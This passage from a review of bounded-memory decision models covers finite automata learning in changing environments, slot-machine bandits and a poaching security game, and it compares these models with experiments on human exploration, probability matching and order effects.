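Unlike Wilson, Halpern and colleagues could not characterize the best automaton for their problem. Making the top state somewhat sticky improves their design in their own example. With three memory states and π = 0.001, the original design earns about 0.30. If the automaton responds to only a quarter of the negative signals in its top state, and the exploration probability p_exp is 0.04, it earns about 0.34. It notices that nature has turned bad a few rounds later, in a period of about 1,000, but it abandons the risky act by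 mistake much less often. Their objection to sticky end states is therefore too strong when change is this rare. The low exploration probability already makes state 0 sticky in effect.

In *The Value of (Bounded) Memory in a Changing World*, Monte and Said (2013) solved a related problem exactly for two and three memory states. Their agent tries to match its act to a state of nature that switches with probability π. Each round, it receives a signal that is right with probability q, whichever act it chooses, so it never needs to explore. They looked for the best automaton among those that treat the two states of nature alike and never move against a signal.

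With two memory states, the best automaton follows the latest signal. If π is at least q(1 − q), this does as well as a Bayesian with unlimited memory. The threshold is 0.21 for signals that are right 70% of the time. When nature changes that often, the Bayesian is never confident enough to keep its belief after a contrary signal, so it too follows the latest one. More accurate signals lower the threshold. At 99% accuracy it is just under 0.01, so remembering one signal can be enough even if nature changes only once in 100 rounds.

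With three memory states, the best automaton depends on how often nature changes. If change is rare, it leaves an end state on a contrary signal with probability

√(2π / ((1 − 2π) q(1 − q))).

For 70% signals and π = 0.001, this is about one contrary signal in ten. Wilson's result has a similar square root. When π is above about 0.087, the automaton moves on every signal. Above about 0.148, it jumps directly between the two end states and never uses the middle one. So between 0.148 and 0.21, a third memory state doesn't improve performance, even though a Bayesian with unlimited memory would still do better. Adding two memory states can help in part of this range.

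Monte and Said's result doesn't give the missing optimum for the 2012 model, because their agent doesn't need to take risks to learn. Kocer includes experimentation in *Endogenous Learning with Bounded Memory*, where an agent with finitely many memory states chooses between two options of unknown type. In *Bounded memory in a changing world*, Chatterjee, Guryev and Hu (2022) return to an agent that decides once, at a random time, but they let nature change before the decision. The best rules can resemble recency bias, which gives later evidence more weight, when the signals are similarly strong, but the best rule ignores the possibility that nature changes when one signal is very informative. Limited memory can favour early or late evidence, depending on the environment.

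### The comparison with people

Halpern and colleagues compare their automaton with people's behaviour in a choice prediction contest. Erev, Ert and Roth (2010), in *A Choice Prediction Competition for Market Entry Games*, had 120 students at Harvard play in groups of four. In each trial, a player either entered a risky market or stayed out. An entrant earned 10 − kE + G, where E was the number of entrants, k was fixed for each game at between 2 and 7, and G was the outcome of a gamble worth zero on average. A player who stayed out won or lost a fraction of G. The players didn't know the formula, but after each trial they saw what they had earned and what the other choice would have paid. Each group played ten games of 50 trials.

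The players entered in about 55% of trials and repeated their last choice in 75%. In the second half of the games, 67% of their choices went to the option that had paid more in the latest trial. The latest trial affected their choices most, and the earlier ones all had about the same effect. Players also gave too little weight to rare outcomes and switched more often when the gamble was hard to predict.

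Erev and his co-authors fitted several models to these results and invited other researchers to predict the results of 40 new games. Their best model was I-SAW, short for inertia, sampling and weighting. A simulated player in this model sometimes explores by entering with probability 0.66, the entry rate in the first trial. Otherwise it may repeat its last choice, though this is less likely if the latest payoffs were surprising. If it does neither, it chooses the option with the higher estimated value. This estimate combines the option's average payoff over all past trials with its average in a random sample of one to three trials.

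*Bounded Memory, Inertia, Sampling and Weighting Model for Market Entry Games* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2011) presents BI-SAW, the model that won the contest. BI-SAW draws the small sample from only the last six trials. Its prediction error on the new games was 1.02, compared with 1.17 for I-SAW. When Chen and colleagues fitted both models to the new games and predicted the old ones, the errors were almost equal, at 1.61 and 1.62, so the evidence for the memory limit is modest. BI-SAW also keeps the average of all past payoffs, which a small automaton could not store exactly.

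The automaton has a counterpart to each part of these models. It explores when it leaves state 0. It shows inertia because it ignores some signals and, from a high memory state, keeps taking the risky act after a few negative ones. Halpern and colleagues interpret its memory state as a small sample of recent signals, since each step up records one more good signal. This comparison is loose, because the memory state is a running tally with a ceiling, whereas a player in I-SAW draws a fresh sample of remembered payoffs each time it estimates the options' values.

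The experiment also lacked the two features that make exploration and inertia sensible for the automaton. Players who stayed out still saw what entry would have paid, so they didn't need to enter to find out. The gamble was drawn afresh in every trial, so no good or bad state of nature lasted for hundreds of rounds. The other players' behaviour could change over time, but the 2012 model doesn't include other players. People may have brought habits from everyday life that work well when conditions persist, but the experiment didn't test this.

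The automaton's resemblance to human players is qualitative, according to the abstract of the 2012 paper, and the review reports no fit to individual choices. The contest scored models on entry rates, average payoffs and switching rates for each game, not on predictions of what a particular person would do next. A quantitative comparison would have to specify the automaton's size and exploration probability. In the numerical example, the automaton switches between acts in about 20% of rounds with two memory states and about 3% with five. The students switched in 27% of trials in the first half of a game and 23% in the second.

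Even a close fit to the first set of games would have been weak evidence. Hariskos, Leder and Teodorescu (2011), in *Market Entry Prediction Competition 2010*, added to I-SAW a tendency to reconsider an option after a very bad result. This reduced the error on the games used for fitting by 11% but raised it on the new games by 6%. A more direct test of the automaton would offer people a safe option that reveals nothing, in a game where the hidden state of nature rarely changes, and try to predict each person's next choice.

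## Tests with slot machines, a poaching game and people

The 2012 automaton had only one risky act to learn about, but a gambler facing a row of slot machines has to learn about all of them at once, and every pull of a poor machine is a lost chance to pull a better one. Mathematicians call this problem a multi-armed bandit. *Bounded Rationality in Las Vegas* (Liu and Halpern, 2020) studies a version in which each machine, or arm, pays 1 with a fixed probability that the player doesn't know, and otherwise pays 0. The player's regret is how much less they earn than the best arm would have earned on average. A strategy is optimal if its regret per pull tends to zero on every bandit.

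Thompson sampling, a Bayesian method from 1933, picks each arm with the probability that it is the best one given the results so far. With unlimited memory, it hardly ever picks a worse arm in the long run. Liu and Halpern prove that no finite automaton can match this. Their theorem covers "generic" bandits, in which the arms all have different success rates and even the best one sometimes fails (with only two arms, both must also sometimes succeed). For any automaton and any such bandit, there is an order of the arms in which the automaton's regret per pull stays above some fixed positive amount. The order matters because an automaton that always pulls arm 1 does perfectly when arm 1 is the best.

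The proof considers two kinds of automata. Some can reach a memory state after which they pull the same arm forever, and a misleading run of results can leave them permanently on an arm that isn't the best. For the others, there is always some run of results that leads away from the best arm. Because the number of memory states is finite, the chance of such a run has a minimum above zero, so the automaton keeps going back to worse arms. Liu and Halpern allow only two pulls for this run, which is too few for an automaton that switches after three failures in a row, but allowing as many pulls as there are memory states repairs the argument. Thompson sampling avoids the problem because its record keeps growing, so each new failure counts for less. More memory states can make an automaton's loss as small as one likes but can't remove it, as with Hellman and Cover's limit for judging a fixed fact.

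### Searching with an aspiration level

Liu and Halpern's own automaton follows Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, searching until an option is good enough. It tests one arm at a time against an aspiration level *a*, a success rate that starts close to 1. A counter begins at 0. After a success it rises by one with probability 1 − *a*, and after a failure it falls by one with probability *a*. The counter therefore changes on each pull by an average of the arm's true success rate minus *a*. If the counter reaches 20, the automaton keeps the arm permanently. If it falls to −3, the automaton tries the next arm. Once the automaton has rejected every arm, it lowers *a* by 0.01 and starts again.

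These thresholds make an arm hard to accept. An arm whose success rate exactly equals the aspiration level has only a 3 in 23 chance (13%) of reaching 20 before −3. The caution is sensible because the automaton tests a rejected arm again at the next level but never reconsiders an accepted one.

Starting with a high aspiration level is slow when all the arms are poor. If 50 arms have success rates spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, bringing the level down to 0.3 takes roughly 23,000 pulls. Liu and Halpern therefore add a quick first search, which lowers the level by 0.1 at a time and drops an arm as soon as the counter reaches −1. This cuts the number of pulls to about 1,000.

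With 50 arms, 100 aspiration levels and 23 counter values, the main search needs 115,000 memory states, which fit in 17 bits. Liu and Halpern compared it in simulations with Thompson sampling, epsilon-greedy and an elimination tournament. Epsilon-greedy usually pulls the arm with the best record but picks a random arm with a small fixed probability ε. The elimination tournament alternates between two arms, drops the loser and brings in the next challenger. The table gives the average difference in success rate between the best arm and the arm chosen after 50,000 pulls.

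| Method | Memory states | Shortfall in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | Unlimited | 0.003 |
| Elimination tournament | About 100,000 | 0.007 |
| Aspiration level | 115,000 | 0.008 |
| Epsilon-greedy | Unlimited | 0.025 |

Epsilon-greedy's poor result depends partly on the choice of ε, because it never stops making that fraction of its pulls at random. The aspiration-level automaton loses accuracy gradually as it shrinks. With 50 aspiration levels instead of 100, its shortfall was about 0.02.

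Liu and Halpern find several human biases in this automaton. It shows an optimism bias by starting with a high aspiration level, and a negativity bias by rejecting an arm after a few bad results but accepting one only after many good ones. If an arm wins by luck, the automaton keeps using it forever, much as some gamblers stay loyal to a "lucky" machine. Cutting memory states can strengthen these tendencies. If the rejection threshold moves from −3 to −1, the chance of accepting an arm that exactly meets the aspiration level falls from 3 in 23 to 1 in 21.

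However, an automaton with limited memory doesn't have to have these biases. Liu and Halpern were looking for a procedure that resembled human behaviour. The elimination tournament treats its two arms alike, and it uses slightly fewer memory states and performs slightly better than their automaton. They object that a gambler using it would have to keep walking between two machines, but that is a problem with switching, not memory. The simulations therefore show that a biased procedure can do nearly as well as an unbiased one. Wilson's result was stronger, because the best automaton there was biased.

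The slot-machine study also had no human players. In *Strategies in the multi-armed bandit*, Hudja and Woods (2025) used people's choices in four bandit problems to analyse commonly suggested strategies. The problems had two or three arms and a fixed or indefinite number of rounds. A similar comparison could include the aspiration-level automaton.

### A poacher with a short memory

*Strategic Play By Resource-Bounded Agents in Security Games* (Liu and Halpern, 2023) compares automata with people. In its game, a poacher and a ranger each choose one of several sites at the same time. If they choose the same site, the poacher loses 1. If they choose different sites, the poacher gains 1 for finding a rhino and 0 otherwise. The ranger's payoff is the negative of the poacher's. Both players know the probability of a rhino at each site.

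The game has one Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Suppose the probabilities of a rhino being at four sites are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. In equilibrium, the ranger visits these sites about 8%, 21%, 31% and 39% of the time, and the poacher visits them 31%, 26%, 23% and 20% of the time. The poacher goes most often to the site least likely to have a rhino because the ranger could easily exploit a preference for the sites more likely to have one. The poacher earns about 0.10 per round.

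People often use probability matching instead, choosing options in proportion to their chances of success. If a light is red 70% of the time and green otherwise, someone who guesses red 70% of the time is right only 58% of the time, compared with 70% for someone who always guesses red. A poacher who matched probabilities would visit the four sites 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the time, which reverses their equilibrium ranking.

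Liu and Halpern's automata use a version of fictitious play, a method in which each player assumes that the opponent will keep choosing sites with the same frequencies as before and picks the best reply. A full record would need unlimited memory, so the automaton stores only M of the opponent's visits. Once its memory is full, each new visit replaces a random old one. With four sites and M = 10, the automaton needs 4,004 memory states. In some versions, the poacher counts the ranger's visit to a site twice if the ranger caught it there.

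In simulations of 1,000 rounds, the automata came close to equilibrium when M was 1,000. With M = 10, the poacher came much closer to probability matching, although it still chose the best reply to what it remembered. The effect is easiest to see with M = 2, where the best reply is the richest site at which the poacher remembers no ranger visit. Against a ranger who plays the equilibrium, the poacher remembers no ranger visit to the richest site 37% of the time, and goes there. From the poorest site to the richest, its frequencies are 0%, 24%, 38% and 37%. This is only roughly matching, since the poacher never visits the poorest site, but it shows that a small sample alone can produce a preference for rich sites.

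A short memory did not reduce the poacher's earnings in these simulations. Liu and Halpern ran eight poacher strategies against four rangers, repeating each 1,000-round game 100 times. Against rangers who didn't adapt, all eight strategies did about equally well. An equilibrium ranger makes every site worth 0.10 to the poacher, and a ranger who matches the rhino probabilities makes each site worth between 0.08 and 0.12, so the choice of site makes little difference.

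The strategies differed when the ranger adapted. A ranger using fictitious play with a long memory tends to return to the same site, so a poacher who has just been caught there should leave. An automaton with M = 10 and double-counting did extremely well against both adaptive rangers. In a separate simulation with M = 1,000, double-counting raised the poacher's earnings from 0.098 to 0.165, and counting each capture five times raised them to 0.205. An equilibrium ranger would have held any poacher to 0.10, so the extra earnings came from the ranger's predictability. They are evidence that the bias helps against a predictable ranger, but a better ranger could remove the advantage.

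Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and Ming Hsu gave a different defence of overweighting extreme events in 2018. In their resource-rational account, a person judges an option by imagining a few of its possible outcomes. A small sample will often miss a rare disaster, so the person does better to imagine extreme outcomes more often than they occur. The bias is useful because the person can imagine so few outcomes, and it helps even without an opponent. In the poaching game, however, Liu and Halpern found that overweighting mattered less when memories were smaller. Limited memory can therefore explain why the poacher matches probabilities, but not why it helps to overweight captures.

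In the experiment, 94 people recruited online each played two games of 100 rounds as the poacher, against an automaton ranger with M = 100. They received $1 plus 10 cents per point. Liu and Halpern grouped the players by the sites they visited in the last 25 rounds, and set aside those who, probably to finish quickly, visited all sites equally or stayed at one. Most players roughly matched the rhino probabilities. Another group seemed to assume that the ranger was matching, and chose sites accordingly. An automaton with M = 2 and double-counting came closest to the matchers' behavior, and one with M = 10 and no double-counting came closest to the other group's.

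These automata reproduced the overall frequencies fairly well but predicted a player's next move much less accurately. The table gives the chance of returning to the same site in the next round.

| Player | After being caught | After finding no rhino | After catching a rhino |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35% | 38% | 49% |
| Automaton, M = 2, double-counting | 0% | 74% | 87% |
| Automaton, M = 10, no double-counting | 43% | 85% | 92% |

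People and automata were both more likely to return to a site after a success than after being caught, but the automata returned far too often when they hadn't been caught. In the game with rhino probabilities of 0.8, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.3, a player who ignored the past and chose sites at random in proportion to those probabilities would return about 30% of the time. After rounds in which they weren't caught, people returned at rates closer to that than to either automaton's.

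### Measuring the burden of memory states

Liu and Halpern chose these values of M separately for each group, after seeing how people had played. With that much freedom, some automaton will usually resemble the data. Similarly, Gabaix and Graeber observe that economists, including themselves, often use complexity as a catch-all or residual explanation. The objection applies less to the slot-machine study, because Liu and Halpern set its thresholds to perform well rather than to fit people, but that study has no human behaviour to explain.

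An experimenter can avoid the objection by changing how much people must remember and predicting the result. In the poaching game, the experimenter could give some players a running tally of the ranger's visits. If a short memory causes probability matching, the tally should reduce it.

In *What Makes a Rule Complex?*, Oprea (2020) measured the burden directly. The 275 participants, mostly undergraduates, followed 14 rules such as "type x until you see b, then type y forever", responding to 20 random letters each time. They then stated how much extra pay they would need to follow each rule again instead of just typing one letter. Oprea had designed the rules as automata, so the number of memory states in each was known beforehand. One more memory state raised the required payment by about 24 cents, or 20%. Fewer than a tenth of the participants were willing to follow the rules without extra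 pay.

This puts a price on the quantity that Rubinstein and later Halpern and Pass left as a free parameter in their models. The price varied widely between people and fell as they practised a rule. The number of memory states is an imperfect measure of difficulty for people. A four-state rule that only required counting to three cost $1.23, compared with $1.73 for another four-state rule with the same number of moves between states. Counting needs many memory states in an automaton but seems fairly easy for a person, which matters for models like the aspiration-level automaton that rely on a counter. Oprea says the experiment was not meant to test automata as models of human thought.

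Banovetz and Oprea (2023), in *Complexity and Procedural Choice*, tested whether this burden changes people's decisions. In their two-armed bandit, whichever arm a player tries first always pays 65 points. The other arm pays a fixed amount, equally likely to be 0, 65 or 100, which the player learns by trying it once. The game has a 10% chance of ending after each round. The best strategy is to try the other arm immediately and go back if it pays nothing. This earns about 735 points on average, compared with 650 for never trying the other arm.

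The best strategy needs four memory states if the player starts with a random arm, because the player has to remember which arm came first and whether the other one has failed. It needs only three if the player always starts with the same arm. A strategy that never explores needs one or two states, and choosing at random needs one. Sixty people had to keep track of the arms themselves, and the keys changed every round so that they couldn't rest a finger on the right one. Another 60 saw on the screen what each arm had paid. In the first group, 35% chose the optimal strategy, compared with 72% in the second. Among those who had understood the instructions well, the figures were 50% and 85%.

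Participants' choice of starting arm suggests that they weren't just confused by the first version. Always starting with the same arm saves a memory state without changing the expected payoff. Among participants with good understanding who played optimally, 75% did this when they had to keep track themselves, compared with 21% of those with the on-screen record. Banovetz and Oprea gave another group a distracting second task. These participants took twice as long to decide but showed no systematic change in strategy, so general difficulty is unlikely to explain the result.

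The objection about free parameters doesn't apply to either experiment, because the number of memory states comes from the task rather than from a fit to behaviour. The experiments show that people avoid procedures with more memory states, but they don't show that this causes the first-impression bias or probability matching, as the models need. People also didn't use randomness the way most of the automata in this literature do. Of those who had to keep track themselves, 42% seemed to switch arms at random whatever they had seen, which takes a single memory state. Very few participants used a better strategy that takes two memory states, which is to leave an arm as soon as it fails and otherwise try the other arm with probability 0.19 each round, forgetting any earlier failure.

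It is also unclear whether memory is the main burden. Banovetz and Oprea note that participants in the 2020 experiment demanded no more pay when earlier letters disappeared from the screen than when the letters stayed visible. This suggests that people mainly dislike having to respond to the same event in different ways at different times, rather than having to remember.

### When first impressions win and when they don't

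The models in which an agent judges a fixed fact predict a first-impression bias, at least over short sequences. Psychologists call this primacy and the opposite effect recency, and experiments have found both. In a 1992 review, Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn concluded that people tend to show primacy when they judge a short series of simple items at the end, and recency when they revise their judgement after each item. With long series, people tended towards primacy in both cases. Daniel Benjamin's 2019 review also covers conflicting results. Some studies found recency, and others found confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes.

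Hogarth and Einhorn's own model treats each judgement as an adjustment from the previous one. According to *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990), the model predicts no order effect when all the evidence points the same way. For mixed evidence, *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports a recency effect, which was stronger when the items differed more and persisted after training.

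Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2006) cite work that associates primacy with judgements people form as information arrives, and recency with judgements they form later from memory. The first association fits Wilson's agent, which keeps a running judgement, but it is harder to reconcile with the recency that Hogarth and Einhorn found when people revised their judgements step by step. People may pay extra attention to the latest item when they have to state a new judgement after each one.

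Recent evidence suggests that averages hide large differences between people. In Sarnoff's *The Structure of Sequential Updating* (2025), participants saw four cards from one of two decks and stated their belief about which deck it was after each card. The order of the cards affected the beliefs of only a quarter to a third of them. When the last card conflicted with the earlier ones, this minority overreacted and often switched to the less likely deck. One more card of the majority colour was enough to correct their beliefs. Participants knew that the deck stayed the same during a sequence, so the possibility of a change doesn't justify the overreaction.

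All the cards stayed on the screen, so participants could read them easily and didn't have to remember them. This removed most of the burden that the models use to explain order effects. Both models predict no order effect in these conditions, and most participants showed none. The models don't explain why a minority gave more weight to the later cards.

Sarnoff also tested whether a person's current belief fully summarizes the earlier evidence. Participants reacted differently to a new card when they had reached their belief by seeing several cards than when the experimenter gave them the same belief as a starting probability. When they had seen the earlier cards, a fourth card that agreed with the majority left them about 7 points more confident with the weaker signals and 14 points more confident with the stronger ones. They seem to have responded to the whole set of cards. Wilson's agent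 cannot do this, because each level of confidence corresponds to a single memory state, but it also never has the earlier cards in front of it.
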